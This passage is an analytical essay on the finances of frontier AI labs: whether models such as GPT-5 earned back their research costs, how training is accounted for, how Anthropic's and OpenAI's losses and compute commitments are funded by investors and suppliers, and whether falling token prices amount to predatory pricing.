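Amodei expects that levelling off to happen. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a model that costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while its successor costs $10 billion to train. He called the numbers stylized. He said compute is growing about threefold a year and the economy can't keep up, so eventually a new model will cost roughly as much as the last. He also expects diminishing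 returns. If a lab raised training from 50 to 70 percent of its compute, the model would improve only a little, and the money might be better spent elsewhere.

Amodei says a lab in that steady state is profitable if its gross margin is higher than training's share of its compute. Suppose the lab pays $100 billion for compute and uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion. Its gross margin on serving them is 67 percent, training's share is 50 percent, and it has $50 billion left before staff and other costs. The rule is equivalent to revenue exceeding the whole compute bill, which outsiders can check without knowing how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but in no quarter of 2025.

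Some of the variation comes from forecasting mistakes, because labs order compute far ahead. According to Amodei, when demand falls short, the spare chips go to research and the lab reports a loss. When demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes chips away from research and the lab reports a profit. A high training bill can therefore partly result from weak sales.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

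Sevilla and colleagues, at Epoch AI, tested the argument on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They had figures only for the company as a whole, so they counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models. These are their estimates, revised in March 2026:

| GPT-5 and everything sold alongside it | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | about 6 |
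| Inference for paying and free users | about −4 |
| **Gross profit** | **about 2** |
| Research from mid-April to early August 2025 | about −5 |
| **Result** | **about −3** |

The estimated gross margin was 30 percent, with a 90 percent chance that it was between 25 and 45 percent. Even at 45 percent, gross profit would have been about $2.7 billion, or about half of research spending. Staff, marketing and office costs for running the service took up most or all of the gross profit. The calculation leaves out Microsoft's share of revenue, which would have made the result worse by up to $1.2 billion.

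The research bill is the least certain part. Sevilla and colleagues counted research spending from the release of o3, OpenAI's previous major model, until GPT-5 went on sale, a period they call only illustrative. They also assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in all of 2025. The audited accounts show $19.2 billion, and the same four-month share of that would be $6.7 billion.

Leaving out the cost of serving free users improves GPT-5's finances a lot, but not enough to cover the cost of research. In 2025, OpenAI kept roughly two thirds of its revenue after the cost of serving paying users. At that margin, $6 billion of revenue leaves about $4 billion.

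The result improves if the model is in use for longer. At its average pace, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn back $5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues also included GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-5 in December. By the end of February 2026, the two models' combined gross profit had reached about $4 billion, but research costs had grown to more than $7 billion. They thought the models might break even with three more months of sales. At a 33 percent margin, OpenAI's reported revenue would have brought the combined gross profit to almost $7 billion by the end of June, which is close to break-even if all later research costs are excluded.

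A rougher test, which avoids assigning months of research to particular models, is to compare OpenAI's gross profit in one year with its research costs the year before. Its gross profit of $5.6 billion in 2025 didn't cover the $7.8 billion it spent on research in 2024, even though the profit figure probably excludes some of the cost of free users. To cover its 2025 research, OpenAI needs a gross profit of $19.2 billion in 2026, or 55 percent of the roughly $35 billion it reportedly expects in revenue. Its February forecast implied a margin of 53 percent after paying for all users' inference, so it could come close if costs stayed near the plan.

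Anthropic's recent models pass a much harsher test, in which six months of sales must cover eighteen months of training and serving. From April to September 2026 the company took in $28.5 billion, or at least $25.7 billion after resellers' reported shares of up to 10 percent. All of its compute from April 2025 to September 2026 cost about $25.3 billion. This comparison doesn't count the $8.9 billion that customers paid in the first twelve of those months. It also leaves out researchers' pay and any discounts from suppliers, but it includes training for models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Amodei's claim looks right for the models his company sold in mid-2026, while the evidence is against it for OpenAI's models in 2025.

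### Experiments and final training runs

Before the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, a lab runs many smaller experiments to choose the design and the data. Some of these experiments fail, and a lab may also abandon a large model that turns out badly. In his examples, Amodei gives one training cost per model and doesn't specify how much of this work it covers.

Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models it released. No lab publishes an exact split. Compute is also only part of the cost of research. Of the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI's research in 2025, $8.3 billion was for AI compute, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data, and the rest for other computing and offices.

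Whether GPT-5 made money depends on which research costs you count. Its gross profit of $2 billion was about 40 percent of OpenAI's research bill in those months, so it lost money if you count all of that research. If you count only the final training run and the experiments that directly shaped it, GPT-5 made money as long as those cost less than $2 billion.

The narrow definition is useful to a lab deciding whether to release a model it has already developed, because the money for failed experiments has been spent either way. But it makes the business as a whole look better than it is, because failures are a normal part of finding out what works. A drug maker likewise has to recover the cost of failed drugs from the ones it sells. Moving a cost from one model to another doesn't remove it, so over several generations of models, gross profit has to cover all the research.

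### How long a model keeps selling

Customers move to new models quickly. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But most of that movement may have been from one Claude model to another, so the figure is weak evidence of how many customers would have gone to a rival if Anthropic had released nothing.

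Some models keep earning money after they stop being the flagship. FutureSearch found that average industry margins held up in 2025 because use shifted toward cheaper older models and business contracts, while margins on the newest models did not improve. The four-month life that Epoch AI's main calculation gives GPT-5 may therefore be too short, because it excludes the model's sales after December. But the calculation also counts sales of older models in the months before as if they were GPT-5's.

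The effect of a rival's release is harder to measure. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months. Yet OpenAI's monthly revenue rose from about $1 billion in July 2025 to $1.7 billion in December and $2.1 billion in February. Customers didn't leave all at once, although fast growth in the whole market could have hidden many departures.

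Anthropic had a similar experience in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue growth slowed to 47 percent from 144 percent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that compared less well with rivals' models, including OpenAI's Astra, and mentions that summer may also have reduced demand. Anthropic still kept enough customers to continue growing.

How long a model keeps selling can determine whether it recovers its training cost. PitchBook estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears in 6 to 12 months. Suppose model B's sales start at 400 a year and shrink at the same rate. If they halve every six months, B earns about 290 in total and has 190 left after serving, less than the 300 it cost to train. If they halve every twelve months, it earns about 580 and has 385 left, enough to cover training. Actual sales may fall more slowly because of switching costs.

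Lower prices can shorten a model's profitable life even when customers stay. If the lab has to cut the price of model A by 40 percent halfway through its year, and customers use it just as much, revenue falls from 300 to 240. The serving cost is still 100, so lifetime profit drops from 100 to 40.

Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely. Fortune (2026) reports that open-weight models push inference prices down by an estimated 30 to 50 percent a year. The blog article *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance typically falls 50-fold in a year. Its example is Qwen 3.5-35B, an open-weight model that matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Sonnet.

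The 50-fold figure measures the fall in the lowest price for a fixed quality of answer, which is often offered on a newer and smaller model. A lab's own prices and revenue don't necessarily fall that fast. A lab can keep charging high prices to customers who want the best available model, but only if it has such a model.

### If a lab stopped training

That dependence is the main reason to call training a running cost. Patel suggested to Amodei that a lab without a new model would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins. Amodei agreed that a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and have no demand. The blog article *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes a similar worry that open-weight models could catch up with a lab that stopped developing new models, and offer much the same abilities at a far lower price.

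Anthropic's prospectus supports the same conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to speed up its own research.

Two months is probably too pessimistic, given how OpenAI's revenue held up after Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI was behind for a few months, and customers expected it to catch up. They would have much less reason to stay with a lab that they knew would never release another model.

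Training can be a running cost and an investment at the same time. Suppose a lab has to spend $100 million a year on training to keep up with its rivals, and spends another $200 million hoping to triple its sales. The first $100 million is like a shop's spending on repairs, because the existing business would shrink without it. The other $200 million is an investment in growth. If the lab's rivals then double their spending, it may need $200 million a year to keep up, and half of what looked like investment becomes a running cost.

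Outsiders can't observe this split, and a lab may not know it either. The split matters a great deal in the long run because a lab can cut growth spending when it wants a profit but has to keep paying for the rest. Patel argued that Amodei's steady state may never arrive because margins depend on being ahead of the alternatives, so labs have to keep making progress forever.

Amodei answered that an industry with a few large firms, such as cloud computing, can stay profitable without a monopoly. He argued that entry costs so much that few companies try, and that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He accepted that this cost barrier could disappear if AI systems learned to build new models themselves. His comparison with cloud computing works better if training costs rise slowly. A cloud company's data center keeps earning money after a competitor opens a better one,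 whereas a model can lose much of its value within months.

### Expensing training or spreading it

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it, but US accounting rules generally require them to record their own research as an expense when it happens, because nobody can be sure at that point that it will lead to a product that sells. International rules treat some late-stage development as an asset if the company can show that it is likely to pay off.

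Owning or leasing equipment doesn't change how a lab accounts for training. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic's new equipment leases to an oil company's wells, but each month's share of the lease cost is still an expense for that month. If the lab used the equipment to train a model that month, the expense counts as research, and the lab records no asset for the model.

The invented lab shows what would change if accountants spread training over a model's selling life. Here model B has weak sales, and the lab trains no third model:

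| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Serving cost | 0 | −100 | −133 | −233 |
| Money spent on training | −100 | −300 | 0 | −400 |
| **Profit if training is an expense at once** | **−100** | **−100** | **267** | **67** |
| **Profit if training is spread over sales** | **0** | **100** | **−33** | **67** |

Both methods give the same total, and the lab spends the same cash either way. Under the current rules, the lab reports its best result in year 3, when it has no new model coming and is selling one that never earned back its cost. Spreading the cost shows B's loss, but it also makes year 2 look good even though the lab is spending heavily on a model that won't earn back its cost.

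Spreading the training cost would also let managers choose the period to spread it over. If they assumed that B would sell for two years, they would charge only 150 to year 3 and report a profit of 117. If customers then left, the lab would have to write off the other 150 at once. Models last between four months and two years, so even an honest estimate could easily be wrong by half.

The choice of accounting method makes little difference to a lab that spends the same amount on training every year, but it can change the reported loss by billions of dollars for one growing as fast as OpenAI. If OpenAI had spread the cost of each year's research evenly over that year and the next, its 2025 operating loss would have been about $15 billion instead of $21 billion. If it had charged the whole cost to the following year, the loss would have been $9.5 billion, and it would have started 2026 with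 $19.2 billion of research costs still to charge against that year's sales.

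## Who pays for the losses: investors, suppliers and lenders

Spreading the cost of training over several years changes when a loss appears, but someone still has to supply the cash when payment is due. Venture capital firms, usually named as the source, pool money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families to buy shares in young companies. They backed both labs early on, but the sums are now too large for them. Seven investors jointly led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, which the blog anintent takes as a sign that no single firm could supply that much.

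### Where the money came from

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. At least $23 billion of that came from Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing capacity. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, and another $5 billion in April 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March. State funds also invested, including Singapore's GIC, which co-led the $30 billion round in February.

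In November, Anthropic completed its stock market listing, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors report that seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of the combined total after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Source of Anthropic's money | $ billion | Share |
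|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google, before July 2026 (at least) | 23 | 9% |
| All other investors before July 2026 | 118 | 46% |
| Seven suppliers, November 2026 | 26 | 10% |
| Public shareholders, November 2026, after fees | 91 | 35% |
| **Total** | **258** | **100%** |

Suppliers therefore provided at least 19 percent. The true share is higher, because the second line includes earlier investments by Google and investments by other suppliers, such as Microsoft. That line also includes money from venture firms, hedge funds, mutual funds and state funds, so venture capital can account for less than half of the total.

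The term fits OpenAI's recent funding even less well. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The first $110 billion it announced was from Amazon ($50 billion), the chip company Nvidia ($30 billion) and SoftBank ($30 billion). Amazon and Nvidia supply OpenAI, so about two thirds of the round came from suppliers, although $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on later conditions.

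OpenAI has since sought more private money. It recently cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, still 47 percent above March's valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI raised $50 billion at $1.25 trillion, the existing owners would give up 4 percent of the company, compared with about 6 percent at March's valuation.

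### Money raised and money used

Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of its $141.1 billion at the end of June. The money from Amazon and Google alone was more than twice the $9.4 billion difference. Three months later the company held $131.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), so the third-quarter operating loss had not reduced its cash.

Existing shareholders covered another $3.0 billion of third-quarter costs without paying any cash, through the shares that Anthropic gave to employees and charities.

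Anthropic has also arranged to borrow or raise much more if it needs to. At the end of September it had $14.8 billion of unused bank credit. Its suppliers have conditionally offered a further $67 billion: up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $15 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google. Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity arrives, and Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

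### When a supplier is also an investor

Suppose a cloud company pays a lab 10 for shares, and the lab spends the 10 on renting chips from the same cloud company. Providing the chips costs the cloud company 7 in equipment, electricity and staff. Investors then decide the lab is worth twice as much.

| Step | Cloud company's reported profit | Cloud company's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the lab's shares | 0 | −10 |
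| Rents out chips for 10 | +3 | +10 |
| Pays for equipment, electricity and staff | (included above) | −7 |
| Marks up its shares | +10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+13** | **−7** |

The cloud company reports a profit of 13, although it has 7 less in cash. The 10 it invested came back as payment for computing, but its shareholders still paid for the chips and electricity, and received part of the lab in return. If the lab used that computing to serve customers who paid it 20, then new money also came in from outside the two companies. Without such customers, the cloud company has exchanged computing that cost it 7 for shares that may be worthless.

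Amazon's paper gains on Anthropic are far larger than its investment. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon had invested $13 billion by the end of September, when it valued its stake at $238.7 billion. The stake had been valued at about $74 billion in an April filing. Such values depend partly on the valuation method. Amazon recorded its convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded the same notes at $130.5 billion, a difference of $15.7 billion, which is more than all the cash Amazon had invested.

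Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, much more than Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Amazon's $13 billion would cover 12 percent of that spending, or 25 percent if Anthropic also drew the other $15 billion. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that have not yet turned into shares. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the repayment from what it owes Anthropic under other contracts, which would reduce the cash Anthropic receives from Amazon as a customer.

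At OpenAI, an even smaller share of the money paid to a supplier can have come from that supplier's own investment. Microsoft had committed a total of $13 billion in funding to OpenAI, according to its annual report for fiscal 2025. In 2025 alone, OpenAI recorded $17.2 billion in costs for payments to Microsoft, about half of its total spending. Most of the money Microsoft has earned from OpenAI must therefore have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

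Two suppliers can report very different profits from similar deals if they account for their stakes in their customers differently. Microsoft, unlike Amazon, has used the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over a company books its share of that company's losses. Microsoft therefore recorded part of OpenAI's loss, on a separate line from its revenue from selling capacity to OpenAI.

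Circular deals can make demand for a supplier's services look stronger than it is. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion equals about 19 percent of the contracted future revenue that Amazon's cloud business reported in September. How much of the $110 billion Amazon collects depends on how much Anthropic can earn or raise. But a circular payment doesn't by itself mean Anthropic's customers pay too little. That depends on whether Amazon charged Anthropic a fair price.

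### Whether labs get compute below the market price

If suppliers undercharge, a lab can show a good margin while someone else pays part of the serving cost. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the chip prices in the contracts it filed, so the contracts don't show whether its suppliers undercharge. Anthropic says its long-term capacity costs much less than its short-term capacity, but that could be an ordinary discount for a large order and a long contract.

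Free credits would be a clearer subsidy. If a cloud company gives a lab credit as a welcome offer, the lab uses the chips without recording a cost, and its margin falls when the credit runs out. A lab that issues shares in exchange for credit has paid for the compute, so it should record the compute at full price.

A low introductory price has a similar effect. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX has a full price of $1.25 billion a month, so two full months would have cost $2.5 billion. SpaceX's AI business booked only $1.6 billion from all its new cloud contracts in the second quarter. The difference of at least $0.9 billion is almost as large as Anthropic's $974 million operating profit for that quarter. If SpaceX charged less at first, much of that profit may have depended on the discount, but if the contract started partway through May or SpaceX delivered the machines gradually,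 Anthropic paid less because it received less.

SpaceX is unlikely to sell Anthropic cheap compute after the first months, because the two companies compete. Anthropic will also be able to leave the SpaceX contracts within a year, so these contracts may be part of the short-term capacity that Anthropic described as expensive.

Broadcom helps less directly. A separate financing company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors report that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover their losses up to that amount. Lenders charge less interest when a large company guarantees a loan. If the guarantee lowers the rate by two percentage points, it saves $580 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's compute expense at the third-quarter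 pace. Broadcom's shareholders bear the risk, though the company also profits from making the chips.

Broadcom has offered Anthropic an expensive loan of $42 billion. Anthropic can use it only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom, by issuing notes instead of paying cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and settled the note after five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. The rent would still count as an expense, so the operating margin would be the same as if Anthropic had paid cash.

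A lab can also pay for cheaper compute by selling shares to its supplier at a discount. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). At $800 billion, Amazon's new shares would have been worth about $11.4 billion. Anthropic signed its $110 billion contract with Amazon in the same month. No report establishes a link between the two deals, but if the discount was part of the price of that capacity, the true cost was about $6.4 billion, or 6 percent, higher, and Anthropic's other shareholders bore it. Investors who put in $30 billion in February also bought at a valuation of $350 billion, not counting the money they added.

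These forms of help are far too small to explain Anthropic's margin after compute and reseller costs. That margin would disappear only if the market price of compute were 1.6 to 1.9 times what Anthropic paid.

### How long the chips last

A larger error is possible if suppliers are wrong about how long their chips will earn money. Suppose a server costs $300,000 to buy and $15,000 a year to run, and a cloud company rents it out for $80,000 a year:

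| | Lasts six years | Lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per year | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Running costs per year | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| **Total cost per year** | **$65,000** | **$115,000** |
| **Profit or loss per year** | **$15,000** | **−$35,000** |

If the cloud company assumes the server will last six years, it reports a profit from the start. If the server is worthless after three, the company has to write off the remaining $150,000 at once, and its shareholders will have subsidized the lab. The lab's accounts would have been correct throughout, because it paid the rent it agreed to.

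In this example, the true cost is almost 1.8 times what the supplier assumed. An error of that size across all of Anthropic's suppliers would wipe out its third-quarter margin after compute and resellers. But that margin also has to cover training, so serving customers could still be profitable.

Recent rental prices suggest that chips keep their value for more than three years. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and its rental price was still rising in the spring of 2026. But a shortage helped cause that rise, and the chips could lose value quickly if supply caught up with demand.

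### How much Anthropic has promised to buy

A compute commitment is a lab's promise to pay for future computing capacity, made before it knows how much it will need. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay the difference if it uses less than the minimum. A lab that committed to spend $100 and used only $60 worth of capacity would owe another $40.

The totals quoted for Anthropic differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they cover different contracts. The October prospectus left the overall total blank, so reporters added up the agreements they could find.

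| Total | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 billion | AllMind, before the prospectus | Deals Anthropic had announced |
| $475 billion or more | Kahn, October 26 | Cloud capacity |
| $630 billion | Tully, October 27 | Seven cloud contracts and equipment leases |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire, November 14 | Contracts on its own list, including upper limits |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October 26 | Cloud capacity and chip leases |
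| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

The first figure is from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and the last is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The last two rows are the most complete because they come from the company, but they leave out extra capacity on Google's chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

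Anthropic may be able to avoid paying about a quarter of the $895.4 billion. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is in contracts that allow termination or depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives a lower non-cancelable total, $441.7 billion, mostly because it lists fewer contracts. Its figure for partly cancelable contracts, $218 billion, is close to AdValorem's.

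Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but because it can cancel them, it is committed to paying far less. The original agreement was for $1.25 billion a month. With the agreements added since, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. From December onward, Anthropic is therefore bound to pay at most about $22 billion.

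The minimums with Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) are much harder to escape. Anthropic can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the problem. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity.

The payments extend to 2045, but half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of that in the twelve months from October 2026, then an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, compared with third-quarter revenue at an annual pace of $68 billion. Kahn reports that in June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service.

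Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its capacity around a weak scenario that it expects to beat nine times out of ten, because too little capacity would send customers to rivals and too much could leave it unable to pay. If its forecast is sound, Anthropic should be able to pay for the non-cancelable capacity even if growth disappoints, but outsiders can't check the forecast.

### OpenAI's commitments

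AIStockWire puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of that is with the software and cloud company Oracle, and $250 billion is with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion from OpenAI. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon together account for 94 percent of OpenAI's total.

OpenAI has not filed its contracts, so most of their cancellation terms are unknown. Its total commitments could include large amounts that it can avoid paying. If they don't, OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic. On AIStockWire's figures, OpenAI's commitments are about 18 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic's are about 10 times.

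### If half the capacity stands idle

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over twelve months. In the second quarter it spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, and at that rate $70.7 billion would support about $147 billion of revenue. If customers buy less, revenue falls but the payments stay the same.

| Share of capacity in use | Revenue | Compute | Margin after compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 147 | 70.7 | 52% |
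| 75% | 110 | 70.7 | 36% |
| 50% | 74 | 70.7 | 4% |
| 40% | 59 | 70.7 | −20% |

With half the capacity idle, resellers' shares of 6 to 10 percent would turn the remaining 4 percent margin into a loss, even before Anthropic paid its staff. At the third quarter's rate of 58 cents, the margin at half use would be minus 16 percent. The calculation is rough because some of the payments may be for capacity that Anthropic will use later.

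Anthropic needs to grow to avoid this. Its October run rate of $80 billion is only slightly above the revenue in the third row. It has time to adjust because the capacity arrives over the year, and it can cancel some contracts. It could also rent spare machines to other companies, though probably at a low price if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

A lab's serving margin might not reveal the problem, because a lab that uses idle chips for research can record their cost there. Suppose a lab has revenue of 100 and pays 40 for the chips that serve customers, which gives it a serving margin of 60 percent. Demand then halves, and the lab moves half of those chips to research. It now counts only 20 of cost against revenue of 50, so its serving margin is still 60 percent. But it still pays 40 for all the chips, which leaves it with 10 instead of 60.

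Investors would pay for idle capacity first. Anthropic's cash at the end of September and the money from its listing come to about $249 billion, enough to cover payments of $70.7 billion a year for about three and a half years even with no revenue. If that money ran out, the loss would pass to suppliers and lenders, and the smaller suppliers would suffer most. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with each supplier equals 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue, 63 percent of SpaceX's, and about 23 times the revenue of Nscale, a data-center company.

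## Whether investor money holds prices down

The labs have raised enough money to sell at a loss for years if they choose to. If they do, customers will probably have to pay more once investors stop funding the losses. Prices that already cover costs wouldn't have to rise when the funding stops.

### Introductory and predatory prices

Companies often use introductory pricing, selling a new product cheaply so that people will try it. A magazine that offers three months for the price of one loses money on each new reader and expects to earn it back from those who stay. Introductory pricing is generally legal, and it can succeed without any rival leaving the market.

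In predatory pricing, a seller charges less than its costs to drive out rivals, planning to raise its price above the competitive level once they give up. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, a plaintiff has to prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses later.

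The Court did not say which measure of cost to use. Many judges compare the price with average variable cost, which counts only the expenses that rise with output. The Harvard law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed this test in 1975 as a substitute for comparing the price with marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which is hard to measure.

A lab that sells a million tokens for $1 might spend 40 cents on inference and $1.20 on training, with the training cost spread over all the tokens it sells from that model. Counting both costs, it loses 60 cents per million tokens. The price still passes Areeda and Turner's test, which counts only costs that rise with use, in this case inference. For an AI company, passing the test is therefore roughly the same as having a positive serving margin.

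The requirement to show a prospect of recovering losses reflects a belief that predatory pricing is seldom profitable. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) traces this belief to economists at the University of Chicago. John McGee argued in 1958 that a predator with 75 percent of a market loses about three times as much as all its rivals together, because it sells three times as much, and that the rivals can close until the price goes up. In 1971 Roland Koller examined 26 federal cases that plaintiffs had won, and concluded that the defendant had attempted predation in only seven and succeeded in four. Later economists showed that predation can be profitable when rivals, or their lenders, can't tell whether a low price reflects low costs. Their work has had little effect on the courts, and plaintiffs almost never win.

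### Uber and venture predation

Wansley and Weinstein argue that a start-up's investors can profit from predatory pricing even if the company never recovers its losses. The investors pay for below-cost sales, the company takes most of the market, and the investors sell their shares to people who expect it to raise prices. If the expected profits never come, those buyers bear the loss.

Uber is their main example. It raised around $24 billion from private investors and used it to pay for cheaper rides and higher driver earnings. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of the combined market with taxis rose from 12 percent in January 2015 to 76 percent in February 2020. Uber lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before its stock market listing, and it reported no operating profit until the second quarter of 2023. Benchmark, an early investor, made about $5.8 billion.

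Fares rose as the subsidies shrank. The price of a ride-hailing trip went up 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021. The news report that gave this figure attributed the rise to a shortage of drivers, so it doesn't reflect the lost subsidies alone. Lyft, Uber's main competitor, still had about a quarter of the US market in 2023. Fares could therefore rise without Lyft leaving the market, perhaps because neither company could keep losing so much money.

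Uber's costs also differ from an AI lab's. Wansley and Weinstein say Uber never became more efficient than its competitors. The cost of serving a token falls every few months, unlike drivers' pay, so a lab's low early price doesn't necessarily depend on a subsidy.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Price compared with serving cost | What happens to the price later |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory pricing | Below or close to it at first | Rises once customers have settled in |
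| Classic predation | Below | Rises after rivals leave |
| Venture predation | Below | Stays low until early investors sell, then may rise |
| Competition with falling costs | Above | Falls as costs fall, even if funding tightens |

The company-wide accounts support the last row on the first prediction. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its whole compute bill in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue was well above its recorded cost of revenue. In *Venture Predation* (2023), their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Wansley and Weinstein propose that courts drop the recovery requirement or accept proof that investors expected recovery. A plaintiff would still have to show a price below cost, which would be hard for a lab's sales as a whole. Free plans and the heaviest subscribers are the clearest exceptions.

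### List prices since 2023

These are launch prices for a million tokens:

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
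| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

Prices for comparable ability have fallen much more consistently than prices from one model to the next. OpenAI's input price fell by 96 percent between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then quadrupled with GPT-5.5, but these models differ greatly in ability. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which it says performs as well on most work, for 60 percent less per token. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, finds GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than four weeks earlier at five times the price. OpenAI still recommends Astra for some of the most complex programming.

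Prices have fallen far more over a longer period. In July 2026 OpenAI described its small GPT-5.6 Luna as comparable to the best models of a year before, which were far ahead of GPT-4. Luna's successor is better still and costs 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). A developer who needs only GPT-4's level of ability therefore pays at most 1/300 of the 2023 price for input and 1/120 for output.

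Some prices did rise. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* puts GPT-5.5 at roughly double the price of GPT-5.4, which was barely six weeks old. Zhipu reports that its average API price doubled in 2026. But no major rival had left the market in either case, and OpenAI's increase didn't last. GPT-5.6 Sol launched at GPT-5.5's price, and in August OpenAI cut that price by 20 percent for input and a third for output. GPT-6 Sol then cost half the reduced price, which put it below GPT-5.4.

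Two temporary offers give a more direct test of introductory pricing. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at $2 and $10 and intended to raise the price later. In August it made the launch price permanent, and Sacra lists the next version, Sonnet 5.5, at the same rates. OpenAI planned to discount GPT-5.6 Sol for three months starting in August, but after one month it released a successor at half the discounted price. Competition led both companies to keep or cut their prices instead of raising them as planned.

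### The cost of a finished task

A list price shows only part of what customers pay, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* compares the cost of running one collection of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on three models:

| Model | Tokens used | Cost of the tests | Cost per million tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
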